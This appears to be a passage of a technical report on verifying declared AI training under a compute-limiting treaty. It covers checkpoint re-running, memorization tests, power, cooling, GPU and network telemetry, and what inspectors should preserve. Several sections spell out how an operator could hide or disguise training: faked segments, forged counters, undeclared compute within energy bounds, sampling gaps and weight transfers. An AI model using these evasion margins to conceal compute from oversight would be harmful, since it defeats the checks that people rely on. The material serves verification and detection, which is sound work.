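The re-run error is the gap between the original and repeated results, divided by how far the weights moved during the original training segment. A perfect repeat gives zero. A re-run that moved the weights just as far but in an unrelated direction would give about 1.4. Inspectors accept the segment if the error is below a threshold, which they have to set high enough to allow for ordinary noise.

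Repeating a sample of training segments would take considerable but manageable computing. One Solar Open segment in the main phase took 133.5 minutes on 480 GPUs, or about 1,070 GPU-hours. Ten nodes, the number that held one copy of the model, would need about 13 hours to repeat it. The main phase had roughly 716 such segments, so repeating ten would take 1.4% of the original computing. If the operator had faked a tenth of the segments, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of catching at least one, and 29 checks would have a 95% chance. If it had faked only 1%, ten checks would probably find nothing.

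For this reason, Choi and colleagues add a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. Models do slightly better on text they have just seen. The test measures this advantage by subtracting the model's error on a given training text from its average error on texts it never trained on. In experiments with GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models, the advantage peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had seen the text, then faded. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging, though Solar Open is a hundred times the size of the larger one.

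The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the operator skipped. For each text, inspectors measure how much the advantage grew between the two checkpoints, then set a threshold that 10% of the unseen texts fall below. Skipped texts would behave like unseen texts, so about 10% of them would fall below it too. If only 3% of the declared texts fall below the threshold, the operator can have skipped at most 3/10, or 30%, of the declared texts. Both measurements need only a small sample of texts and no retraining.

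This test finds missing data but not necessarily extra data. An operator that trained on everything it declared, plus much more, could still pass. For a treaty that limits computing, extra training is the more serious violation, and repeating the segment is a better test for it because the re-run would not reproduce the saved checkpoint. Timing can also help reveal extra training. If a re-run on the same kind of chips takes 90 minutes and the original took 133, inspectors should ask what the chips were doing for the other 43 minutes.

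None of this is possible with only the final weights. Inspectors could test what the model can do, but could not tell how it was trained. An operator could also present the finished weights as the starting point of a short, legal run. Choi and colleagues want developers to prevent this by committing to the random seed and the data order before training begins. At an undeclared site, nobody will have done so, and a freeze comes too late to require it for past runs. A freeze can still limit the time available for forgery. An operator that must fix the contents of its checkpoints within hours of the request, for example by handing over their hashes, has little chance to fabricate the history of a run that took months.

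### Why an honest run can fail the test

Two runs with the same code, data and seeds do not end with exactly the same weights. Chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. The differences grow over thousands of iterations, so inspectors should compare short segments. They can also rerun a segment twice to see how much variation is normal.

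When Inclusion AI trained its 103-billion-parameter model on two types of GPU, the differences in loss hovered around zero and averaged less than one part in a thousand. This suggests that inspectors with different chips could reproduce a loss curve quite well. It is weaker evidence that they could reproduce the weights, since two models with different weights can make equally good predictions. In StepFun's early experiments, the loss sometimes jumped and never recovered, but resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the jump. A re-run of that segment could therefore lack the original's jump even if the operator had declared everything correctly.

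Developers also change checkpoints by hand. StepFun tried to control some unstable weights by scaling them down in the saved file, outside the training program. Inclusion AI merges several checkpoints into one instead of gradually reducing the size of the weight updates at the end of a run. Retraining from the previous checkpoint would not reproduce either result. Inspectors can repeat these operations in minutes if the operator recorded them, but an unrecorded change looks like tampering.

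Secrecy is the hardest obstacle. To repeat a segment, inspectors need the weights, the code and the data, which is everything a rival would need to copy the model. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspectors can be trusted with all of it and leave the problem to later work. Scher and Thiergart would run the test in a data center that both countries trust, which would output only whether the declared work was correct. They call this "a tall order", since governments may one day guard their AI code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. They estimate that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, but that data centers could start keeping the necessary transcripts in less than a year. The records are therefore worth preserving even where nobody can yet check them safely.

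### The minimum useful set

An operator may not have room to keep every checkpoint, so a freeze should state what it must keep in any case.

A freeze would first have to capture the latest full checkpoint. Inspectors could test the model it contains and use its step number to help estimate the size of the training run. The operator could also resume training from it after a halt, which should make the requirement to preserve it easier to accept. A copy of the weights alone would only let inspectors test the model.

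The second part is a series of checkpoints spaced over the whole run. These should be kept in neighboring pairs, for example ten pairs spread over the run, with extra ones wherever the text length or the batch size changed. Keeping one checkpoint a week would also save space, but each segment would then be a week long and take about 75 times as much computing to repeat as a normal one. Ten pairs and the latest checkpoint would take up about 27 TB on the Solar Open cluster. The inspectors should choose the pairs, since an operator could choose only stretches where it had been honest. Until they have chosen, the hold should cover every checkpoint that exists. If the run started from an existing model, the operator has to keep that model too. If it started from random weights, the seed and the code are normally enough to recreate them.

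Checkpoints can show that a model changed, but inspectors also need the code, configuration and data order to check whether the declared training changed it. These records are small. The training texts are larger, but inspectors need only those for the segments they might repeat. One Solar Open segment used about 27.5 billion tokens, or 110 GB at four bytes per token, which is less than a tenth of the size of a checkpoint. For reinforcement learning, inspectors need the saved outputs and rewards instead of the texts. The loss log and any notes on manual changes take up almost no space and can keep an honest operator from looking guilty.

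## Power, cooling and chip telemetry

Inspectors depend on the operator for job records and checkpoints, because the operator's own software writes both. Power readings are more independent, since chips must draw power and give off heat to train a model, and the utility owns some of the meters. These readings can show when the chips were working, roughly how hard, and sometimes whether they were training, but not what a model can do or where its weights went.

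### Where the meters are

Electricity passes from the grid through switchboards and panels to the racks, then through each rack's power supplies to the servers and their GPUs. Every stage has meters, which cover less equipment the closer they are to the GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this path at a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 GPUs, where a main switchboard carries about 3 MW and a panel up to 197.5 kW.

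Power readings can differ depending on the meter. The power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstated consumption, so the company's engineers use the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which comes closest to the more accurate panel sensors. Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026), in *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, measured an entire research data center in Trieste for 28 days. When it ran language-model inference, the GPUs' own counters understated the site's energy use by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6, because they leave out the rest of the server and the building. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that the counters have an error of about 5% even for the GPU alone. Inspectors who want to compare GPU logs with an electricity bill therefore need the site's own ratio of total energy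 use to GPU-reported energy use, and the operator should keep its calibration data.

Logging intervals differ even more. A utility's billing meter commonly records one total every 15 to 60 minutes, while a GPU can report its power many times a second. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) gives intervals for rack meters at the cloud company Nebius, and *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives them for the GPUs of an MIT cluster. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) gives them for instruments on the grid.

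| Meter | What it covers | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phasor measurement unit (a fast instrument on the grid) | The site or the area around it | 30 or 60 readings a second | Cheerla |
| Building energy meter | One supply line | 30 seconds | Pasianotto and colleagues |
| Rack power unit | One rack, or each device in it | 20 seconds to 1 minute | *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Pasianotto and colleagues |
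| Rack power supplies | One rack | Every few seconds, each reading averaged over 1 second | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Server management controller (a small separate computer that monitors the server) | One server | 1 second | Pasianotto and colleagues |
| GPU counters | One chip | 0.1 second at MIT, 1 second in Trieste, 30 seconds on the Solar Open cluster | *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Pasianotto and colleagues, Lablup |

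Even the billing record can help, because the operator cannot edit it. NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU B200 server at up to about 14.3 kW, so a job running on 60 of them might draw about 860 kW. The start and end of such a job would be obvious in a small site's 15-minute totals, but in a 30 MW building the job would change the total by less than 3%, which other jobs could easily hide.

### The rhythm of training

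Training and inference may draw the same average power, but training makes it rise and fall regularly. GPUs draw more power while they calculate gradients and less while they exchange them. Because the GPUs work in step, the whole site's demand rises and falls with each iteration. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second. The calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

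Inference lacks this regular pattern. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the power fluctuations of unsynchronized copies partly cancel out. If 100 unsynchronized servers each fluctuate by 100 W, their total typically fluctuates by about 1 kW, compared with 10 kW if they all fluctuate together.

"About once a second" is only a typical figure. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Solar Open was one of the slow runs because each GPU, at 7,200 tokens a second, needed about 16 seconds to process its 28 texts.

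The rhythm can be detected far from the chips. Cheerla describes a year of phasor measurements in which Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found a swing that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. It came from data center workloads switching between high and low power, though it first looked like a fault in the grid's stability. The utility holds such measurements, so if a phasor unit happens to cover a suspected site, a freeze should include its data, which may show the rhythm of past training that is missing from the operator's own logs.

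Some sites smooth out the power swings from training before they reach the grid. Large swings can disturb the power system, so operators and chip makers are adding batteries, capacitors and software to reduce them. Southern Company, a US utility, limits a site's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. Meta's smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's power draw. A flat reading at the building's power input therefore does not rule out training, and the operator should have to tell inspectors what smoothing it uses and when it was on.

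### Detecting the rhythm at the building's meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether an outside party could detect training with a single meter on the building's power supply. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. Its main job took 90% of the power used for AI, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in one set of simulations and inference in the other. They took the training pattern from Ko and Zhu but had to build the inference model themselves, and they made its power draw fluctuate strongly so that the test would not be too easy.

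They also made the training rhythm drift, since an overheating chip or a congested network can slow a whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency misses a rhythm that moves, so their method follows it:

1. Cut a five-minute power trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strong the power swing is at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that frame.
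3. Find the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much.
4. Report training if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score is

score = (sum of log strengths along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

where one step is 1/16 of a cycle per second. A genuine rhythm that drifts slowly loses little for moving, while random noise has no strong path to follow. Viterbi's algorithm finds the best path without trying them all. Researchers have long used the same technique to track submarines by sonar and to search for gravitational waves.

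Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of traces in which inference was the main job exceeded it. With 200 traces of each kind, the tracker detected every training run at small and moderate drift, and 96% at the largest drift tested. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% at moderate drift. The tracker came within four percentage points of the best any detector could achieve on this simulated data.

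The result depends heavily on the meter:

| Readings per second | Averaging time of each reading | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 second | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

A meter therefore needs to take at least 2 readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second covers one whole cycle of a once-a-second rhythm, so the high and low phases cancel. Many meters filter out fast changes before sampling, and these need about 3.4 readings a second. A new instrument could easily meet these requirements, but the rack meters in the first table would not. Logging Meta's rack supplies more often would not help, because they already average each reading over a second.

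An alarm does not prove that training took place. Anything with a similar cycle can trigger the tracker, including a scientific program that repeats the same calculation, a large batch of inference requests, or the controller that regulates a chip's power. The site may also have permission for small training runs, and the tracker cannot measure a run's size. With a 1% false alarm rate for each of the day's 288 five-minute windows, an innocent site would set off nearly three alarms a day. The study tested a rule that accumulates evidence over many windows, and it raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days.

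The larger uncertainty is whether the simulation is realistic. Kimpson and colleagues say the natural next step is to measure real multi-GPU training with an external meter. Dominion's record suggests that the swings reach the grid, but not that the tracker would achieve the same detection rates there. Solar Open's 16-second cycle is also much slower than the rhythms the tracker searches for. The tracker could search for slower rhythms, but it would need longer frames, since a 16-second frame would contain only one of Solar Open's cycles.

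### Telemetry from individual chips

Inspectors can also check individual GPUs for signs of training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters that ordinary NVIDIA GPUs already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

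They gave these readings to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 400. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of readings were enough to get almost the same result. One reading a second was too slow for the building meter, which measures only total power, but it works here because the classifier has nine signals from each chip and can use their levels and how they change together.

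The false-positive rate was 3.06%, so on a cluster like Solar Open's, about 15 of the 504 GPUs would be wrongly flagged at any time if none were training. A single flagged chip is therefore weak evidence of training, but hundreds flagged together would be hard to explain as errors. Accuracy also depends on the hardware. A classifier trained on data from one data center GPU and tested on another was usually more than 90% accurate, but accuracy often fell below 50% when the training data came from a consumer GPU.

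Chip telemetry is hard to trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even high-end GPUs such as the H100 have no built-in sealed logging, and that someone with control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Without a sealed log on the chip, inspectors can read past telemetry only from files the operator saved.

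An external probe avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) describes a test using a current sensor clamped around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. The sensor recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

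Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor does less and the current briefly drops. The classifier performed nearly as well with only one in every 256 readings, or about 39,000 a second, so a slower sensor would have been enough. That rate is still thousands of times higher than a building meter's, and the test covered only one GPU.

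Methods that look for signs of training detect it less often when it is deliberately disguised, sometimes much less often. In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach on one H200: inspectors first record the chip doing the work the operator has declared, then look for anything that does not match. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, divided it into five-second windows, and fitted a model only to idle time and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. Run continuously over a day of recordings, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

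This approach depends on a good reference recording. If inspectors forget to record idle time, for example, the monitor may flag idle chips almost constantly, which is at least easy to notice. Other errors, or a corrupt recording, can make the monitor miss training without any warning. In one such case, a test on a known training job revealed the problem because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the job's windows. Inspectors should run a similar test before relying on a monitor that raises no alarms, although the test does not catch every corrupt reference.

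An operator could not set up the probes from either study within hours of a request. Someone would have to install 504 of them to cover every GPU in the Solar Open cluster. Probes make more sense for a sample of chips once inspectors have arrived.

### What old logs can still show

On the Solar Open cluster, four monitoring programs on each node supplied readings every 30 seconds. Inspectors would need a reading at least every 8 seconds to follow a 16-second training cycle, and more than two readings a second to follow a one-second cycle. The old logs are therefore much too coarse to show these cycles, but they still contain useful evidence.

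Telemetry shows the load level and when it changed. When a job started, the nodes spent about 25 minutes reading the checkpoint and training data from storage, and then GPU utilization jumped. When a GPU failed, one node's readings suddenly diverged from the others'. In one failure, the number of active processes on the affected node dropped to zero while the other 59 training nodes kept running normally.

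Checkpoints are also visible in the telemetry, because GPU utilization dipped during each burst of writing to storage. Lablup classified each interval as saving if the cluster wrote more than 20 GB a second, as loading if GPU utilization was below 50% and the cluster was reading more than 2 GB a second, and as training otherwise. The last rule works only because the cluster was known to be used for training. At a suspected site, an inference service would also be classified as training.

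The repeating dips are better evidence. If 60 nodes pause together every couple of hours for weeks, and write to storage each time, they are very probably running one synchronized job. That job could still be a scientific simulation, which also saves its state, so inspectors should look for the checkpoint files written at those times.

This evidence is easy to lose even if nobody deletes a file. Monitoring systems often save space by downsampling, which replaces old readings with averages over longer periods. Pasianotto and colleagues note that ordinary systems downsample aggressively and tolerate gaps. Even if the GPUs stopped for the 18 seconds of a Solar Open save, the hourly average would fall by only 0.5%, and the dip would probably be invisible. A hold should therefore forbid downsampling as well as deletion. It also has to begin quickly, because Prometheus, a widely used monitoring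 system, keeps its data for only 15 days by default.

Inspectors should also check that the telemetry covers every chip. The MIT logs contain power readings only for GPUs that the scheduler had assigned to a job, so a GPU running work outside the scheduler would not appear in them. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* compared the number of GPUs in the power logs with the number in the job records. The two typically matched, but only after correction for a time-zone difference between the files. The same comparison at a suspected site could reveal missing telemetry, or chips drawing full power with no job assigned to them. The operator would also need to preserve each system's clock settings, because a harmless clock difference could otherwise look like evidence of hidden work.

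### What to start recording

A hold cannot recover data that nobody recorded, so a freeze must also require the operator to record more from the hour of the request. The operator can begin by reading the nine GPU counters once a second on every chip, including those that appear idle. This is practical on existing equipment. In Trieste, the collection program ran in a container on each of about 70 servers, without changes to the installed software, and a month of compressed data took up 366 GB. A cluster that already collects GPU readings every 30 seconds may need little more than a change of settings.

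The order has to specify how the operator measures power as well as how often. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), NVIDIA's standard power reading is an average over one second, so an operator could read it 20 times a second and still get a smooth curve with no visible rhythm. Developers who need more detail use other readings. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power traces from training and inference, includes a trace recorded by reading a different NVIDIA power field every 20 milliseconds. The chips' running energy totals are also worth logging, because inspectors can subtract an earlier total from a later one to get the energy used in between, even if some readings are missing.

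These logs would still come from the operator, so for an independent record inspectors need their own meter on the building's supply or on the supply to each row of racks. Five readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second, would meet the requirements of Kimpson and colleagues with some margin. If batteries smooth the load, the meter has to be between them and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, since they must charge and discharge in time with the training to cancel its swings in power draw. The meter may not be in place until the inspectors arrive, so for the first day there may be only the operator's logs and any phasor data from the utility.

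Added recording will capture no rhythm if the freeze includes a halt or the operator stops the suspicious job when the request arrives. The order to halt could therefore wait until the faster logging has run for perhaps an hour, which would give the tracker 12 five-minute windows. An abrupt stop by a large site can also disturb the grid. If the operator stops the job anyway, even 30-second logs will show the load falling soon after the request, and inspectors can ask why.

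### Heat as a second measure of load

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Inspectors can estimate the load from this heat without using an electricity meter. For a system that carries it away in water:

heat in kW = 4.2 × flow in liters per second × temperature rise in °C

If the Solar Open nodes drew 860 kW and warmed the cooling water by 10°C, the water would have to flow at about 20 liters a second. If the pump logs showed twice that flow with the same temperature rise, the site would be producing twice as much heat as the declared nodes could account for.

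Flow and temperature records from the cooling system can reveal power that the utility's meter misses, such as power from on-site generators. The sensors may belong to a separate building-management system, with its own logs and perhaps its own contractor. A false account of the load would then have to agree with the cooling records as well as the electrical ones.

Heat measurements respond too slowly to show the rhythm of a computing job, because the metal, air and water between the chips and the sensors take time to warm up and cool down. A cooling loop that held 10,000 liters would take about eight minutes to circulate at 20 liters a second, so it would smooth out any faster changes. Its temperature readings could still show when a long job began and ended, and whether the load was steady for days.

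The electricity used by cooling equipment is a less reliable guide to computing load than the heat the equipment removes. At Meta's site, planners allowed about 300 kW for cooling and other mechanical systems on each 3 MW switchboard, but actual use rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the plan. A higher reading might mean more computing or just hot weather. To tell which, inspectors would need outdoor temperatures along with the flow, water temperature and fan records. Server management controllers can add chip temperatures and fan speeds, which Pasianotto and colleagues logged once a second.

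### How far energy limits computation

The energy a chip uses per operation varies a great deal, so an electricity bill does not directly give the size of a training run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range of 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100. Most of the difference came from the number format, because operations on 32-bit numbers used far more energy than operations on 8-bit ones. The values being multiplied accounted for a further factor of nearly two.

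The Solar Open jobs used 812,000 GPU-hours, which comes to 812 MWh at the B200's rated maximum of 1,000 W per GPU. With the same energy, A100s could have performed from 1.5 × 10²³ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a range that includes the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft. If inspectors knew that all the work used 16-bit numbers, the range would narrow to between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴.

The study then asked how much undeclared computing could fit into an energy record that appeared to match the declared work. Its answer takes the form of an upper limit:

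hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy ÷ lowest energy cost per hidden operation

The unexplained energy has two parts, the uncertainty about how much energy the declared operations use and the uncertainty about how much power a chip draws regardless of its work. Hidden operations must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

The limit on hidden computing is highest when declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of the A100's capacity. Uncertainty about the energy that work uses then leaves room for hidden computing equal to 90% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, and uncertainty about the baseline power adds another 26%. The total, 116%, can exceed the chip's 16-bit capacity because hidden 8-bit work could run twice as fast. A real operator might not be able to reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated two runs that used the same total energy even though one did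 extra work equal to 41% of capacity.

The limit would fall to 34% if inspectors could repeat the declared work on their own hardware and knew the clock speed of the original run, though no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. It would fall to 5.9% if they could also assume that the hidden work resembled the layers of a real language model and that the chip was never cold and idle.

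Even 5.9% is a lot of computing on a large cluster. At its 16-bit peak rate, the Solar Open cluster could have performed about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 812,000 GPU-hours. If the A100 percentages applied to it, 5.9% would be 3.9 × 10²³ operations, well above the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. At 41%, the hidden work could exceed the entire Solar Open run.

Energy is more useful for ruling out a large run than for measuring one. Even at the lowest energy use per operation in the A100 tests, reaching the limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 220 MWh, so a site whose A100s used only 50 MWh is very unlikely to have reached it. The 220 MWh figure applies only to A100s, and it might be somewhat lower at other clock speeds, which the study could not test. Inspectors would have to repeat the measurements on B200s before using an electricity bill to clear an operator that runs them.

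## Network records

Power readings show how hard a site's chips worked, but not whether they worked on the same job or what data left the building. Network records can help with both, although most contain byte counts but no content.

### The networks of a training cluster

Lablup describes three networks on the Solar Open cluster, physically separated so that heavy traffic on one can't slow the others. InfiniBand, a fast network developed for supercomputers, joins the GPUs of different nodes, and each node can move up to 400 GB a second over it. A second network links the nodes to storage at 200 gigabits (25 GB) a second. The third, an ordinary Ethernet network, carries management traffic such as logins and monitoring. A cluster also needs an outside connection, at least to bring in training data.

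| Network | Main traffic during training | What it can show | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU network | Weights and gradients, in every iteration | That many nodes worked on one model | Port counters, communication-library traces |
| Storage network | A long read when a job starts, a burst of writing at each checkpoint | When jobs started and saved | Port counters, storage logs |
| Management network | Logins, commands, monitoring data | Who controlled the machines, and from where | Flow records |
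| Outside link | Training data coming in, answers or weights going out | Where a copy of the model may have gone | Flow records |

### Flow records and sampling

A flow record summarizes one network connection over a short interval. In AWS's *Flow log records*, each record identifies the connection by its two addresses, its two port numbers (which usually indicate the kind of service) and its protocol. It also gives the number of bytes and the times of the first and last packets. A long transfer produces many records, and inspectors have to add up their byte counts.

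Routers and switches export flow records in several formats. Cisco developed NetFlow. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) sets out the open standard that followed it. With sFlow, the device sends the headers of randomly chosen packets, and a separate program estimates the flows from them. Cloud companies offer their own versions, which customers can switch on. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* puts the records in the customer's own project, so a hold on them should name the customer as well as Google.

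Flow records are often estimates, because recording every packet would take too much work. Google samples twice. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, explain that a quiet machine may sample every packet but a very busy one only 1 in 1,000, and that the customer can then choose to discard a share of the resulting records. Google scales up the counts to compensate. At 95% confidence, the error in a packet count is roughly

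error in % = 196 ÷ √(number of packets sampled)

The error in a byte count is similar if the packets are about the same size. The Solar Open weights, at 204 GB, would fill about 136 million packets of 1,500 bytes. Sampling 1 packet in 1,000 would record about 136,000 of them and give the size to within about 0.5%. At that rate, a short login of 500 packets would have a 61% chance of leaving no record. Sampling therefore hardly affects the evidence of a large transfer, but it can miss the remote session in which someone ordered the transfer or deleted the files afterward. Login records on the machines are a better source for such sessions.

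Gaps can also have innocent causes. According to AWS's *Flow logs limitations*, the service may skip records, for example when it runs short of internal capacity. A status field marks these gaps, so the operator should preserve it along with the byte counts.

### Why flow records usually miss the GPUs

GPUs on different nodes exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network adapter copies data from one machine's memory to another's without involving the operating system. Software that monitors the operating system's network traffic therefore misses these transfers. Flow records from routers and switches don't help with InfiniBand either. The Network Working Group's architecture for IPFIX, a standard for exporting flow records, defines an observation point as a place where Internet Protocol (IP) packets can be observed, and InfiniBand's own transfers don't use IP packets.

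The rule has exceptions on some GPU networks that run over Ethernet instead. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which the Solar Open cluster used for storage, wraps the same kind of transfer in Ethernet packets. According to NVIDIA, packets in the current version of RoCE carry a well-known port number, so switches can recognize them. Google Cloud includes RDMA in its flow logs, but for RoCE it samples only outgoing traffic, so a transfer is recorded only on the sender's side. AWS has its own adapter for this traffic, which also bypasses the operating system, according to the adapter's Ubuntu manual. AWS's *Monitor an Elastic Fabric Adapter on Amazon EC2* says customers can switch on flow logs for the adapter, but the records identify the two ends only by hardware address and leave the port numbers blank. To use these records, inspectors also need a list of which address belonged to which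 machine.

### What the GPU network can prove

Every adapter and switch port counts the bytes it sends and receives. These counters don't show what the data was or, on an adapter, where it went, but they include all RDMA traffic regardless of the job's name. AWS's adapter counts from when the virtual machine started or the driver was last reset, so restarting the machines can erase the totals. A freeze should require the operator to save every counter reading before restarting any machine or resetting any driver. The Solar Open cluster already saved its InfiniBand counters every 30 seconds. All its telemetry for 55 days, covering about 751 kinds of measurement, took up only 126 GB before compression.

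The counters should differ greatly between training and inference for a model like Solar Open. In training, each copy of the model was spread over ten nodes, so each node held a tenth of the weights and had to fetch the rest from the other nine. At two bytes per weight, that is about 184 GB per iteration. Combining the gradients within the ten nodes adds about the same amount, and combining them across the six copies adds about 34 GB. Each node would therefore receive at least about 400 GB every 16 seconds. For inference, the whole model fits on two GPUs in the same node, so the InfiniBand counters would barely change.

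This also gives inspectors another way to estimate the length of a run:

iterations = total bytes received by a node ÷ bytes it receives per iteration

They can measure the second number by repeating a few iterations from a checkpoint with the original settings. The result should roughly match the checkpoint's step number, allowing for work repeated after crashes. If the counters imply twice as many iterations, the operator may have left out a run.

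Larger models make training and inference harder to tell apart because they need several nodes even for inference, and those nodes also exchange a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic between chips in the same server is a useful signal, since both training and inference split work across chips. They also point out that a government in control of a whole data center could divide a large job into smaller, innocent-looking ones. But if those jobs train a single model, they still have to exchange gradients or weights. Counters on the switches between them would record that traffic, or storage counters would if the jobs exchanged files through shared storage instead.

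Inspectors can interpret the switch counters only if they know what each port was connected to. On an InfiniBand network, a program called the fabric manager, or subnet manager, finds every connected port, gives it an address and works out the routes. Its logs and saved maps can show when a machine joined or left the network and might reveal one that the operator has since unplugged, but they don't show what the machines computed.

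### Traces from the communication library

The most detailed evidence comes from the software that the GPUs use to exchange data. On NVIDIA chips this is usually the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL). *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes NCCL Inspector, an add-on that writes a record for every collective operation, an exchange in which a whole group of GPUs takes part. Each record gives the type of operation, the amount of data, the time the operation took, the machine's name, and the number of GPUs and nodes that took part.

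The type of operation can help show whether GPUs were training a model. Training programs combine gradients with ReduceScatter, which adds up numbers from many GPUs and leaves each GPU with part of the total. When Jia and colleagues recorded the training of a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, ReduceScatter accounted for 58.5% of the data exchanged. Another 41.2% came from AllGather, which can collect the weights a GPU doesn't hold. Inference can use both operations too, so inspectors should also look at which GPUs took part. Large ReduceScatter operations between GPUs in many nodes, repeated at regular intervals for days, would be very hard to explain as anything but training. The same traces include traffic within nodes, which the network's port counters miss and which made up about 30% of the total in the 340-billion-parameter run.

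Recording all this slowed training by less than 2%, and the raw log from the 2,048-GPU run took up 17.7 GB. An older cluster may have no such log, because NCCL Inspector first shipped with NCCL 2.28. Solar Open's training, for example, used version 2.27.7. Where the add-on is available, the operator still has to switch it on. NCCL loads add-ons when a job starts, so an inspector who wants these records from a run in progress may have to let the operator save a checkpoint and restart the job.

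Some operators will have older traces that they did not plan to keep. PyTorch, for example, has a "flight recorder" that logs recent collective operations to help engineers investigate a crash. Large runs crash often, so its files may be worth looking for, although they would cover only short periods.

### Bursts on the storage network

Storage traffic during the Solar Open run was easy to interpret. When a job started, the nodes together read up to about 230 GB a second, and each loaded some 200 GB into memory. Reading then fell almost to zero because the training data was already in memory. After that, the main events were checkpoints, when the cluster's write rate peaked at 31 to 43 GB a second. Lablup studied 406 of these bursts in detail, and in 88% of them at least 50 nodes were writing at once.

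The number of bytes written can indicate the model's size even if the operator has deleted the checkpoint. At 12 bytes per parameter, a burst of about 1.2 TB suggests a model with roughly 100 billion parameters. An inference service also reads large files when it starts, but it would rarely need to write a terabyte every two hours. A simulation could leave the same bursts, so they are stronger evidence when combined with the GPU counters and matching dips in power.

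Storage servers may also log which machine opened which file. If these logs record a machine outside the training cluster reading a whole checkpoint, inspectors can check that machine for a copy.

### When weights leave the site

At 10 gigabits a second, a common speed for a business connection, a copy of the Solar Open weights could leave the site in under three minutes. A full checkpoint would take about 16 minutes. Either transfer would stand out in the flow records of a quiet site, and inspectors could use the destination address to decide where to look next. According to Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records*, a record can also name the gateway through which traffic arrived from a company's own site or another cloud, which is useful because a private tunnel can hide the machines behind it.

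Weights usually can't leave the data center directly over the GPU network. The networks described in Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* have no internet access and can't connect to other networks, so a copy has to pass through an ordinary network first, where flow logs can record the transfer. An operator who builds its own cluster can wire it differently, so inspectors should check the cables.

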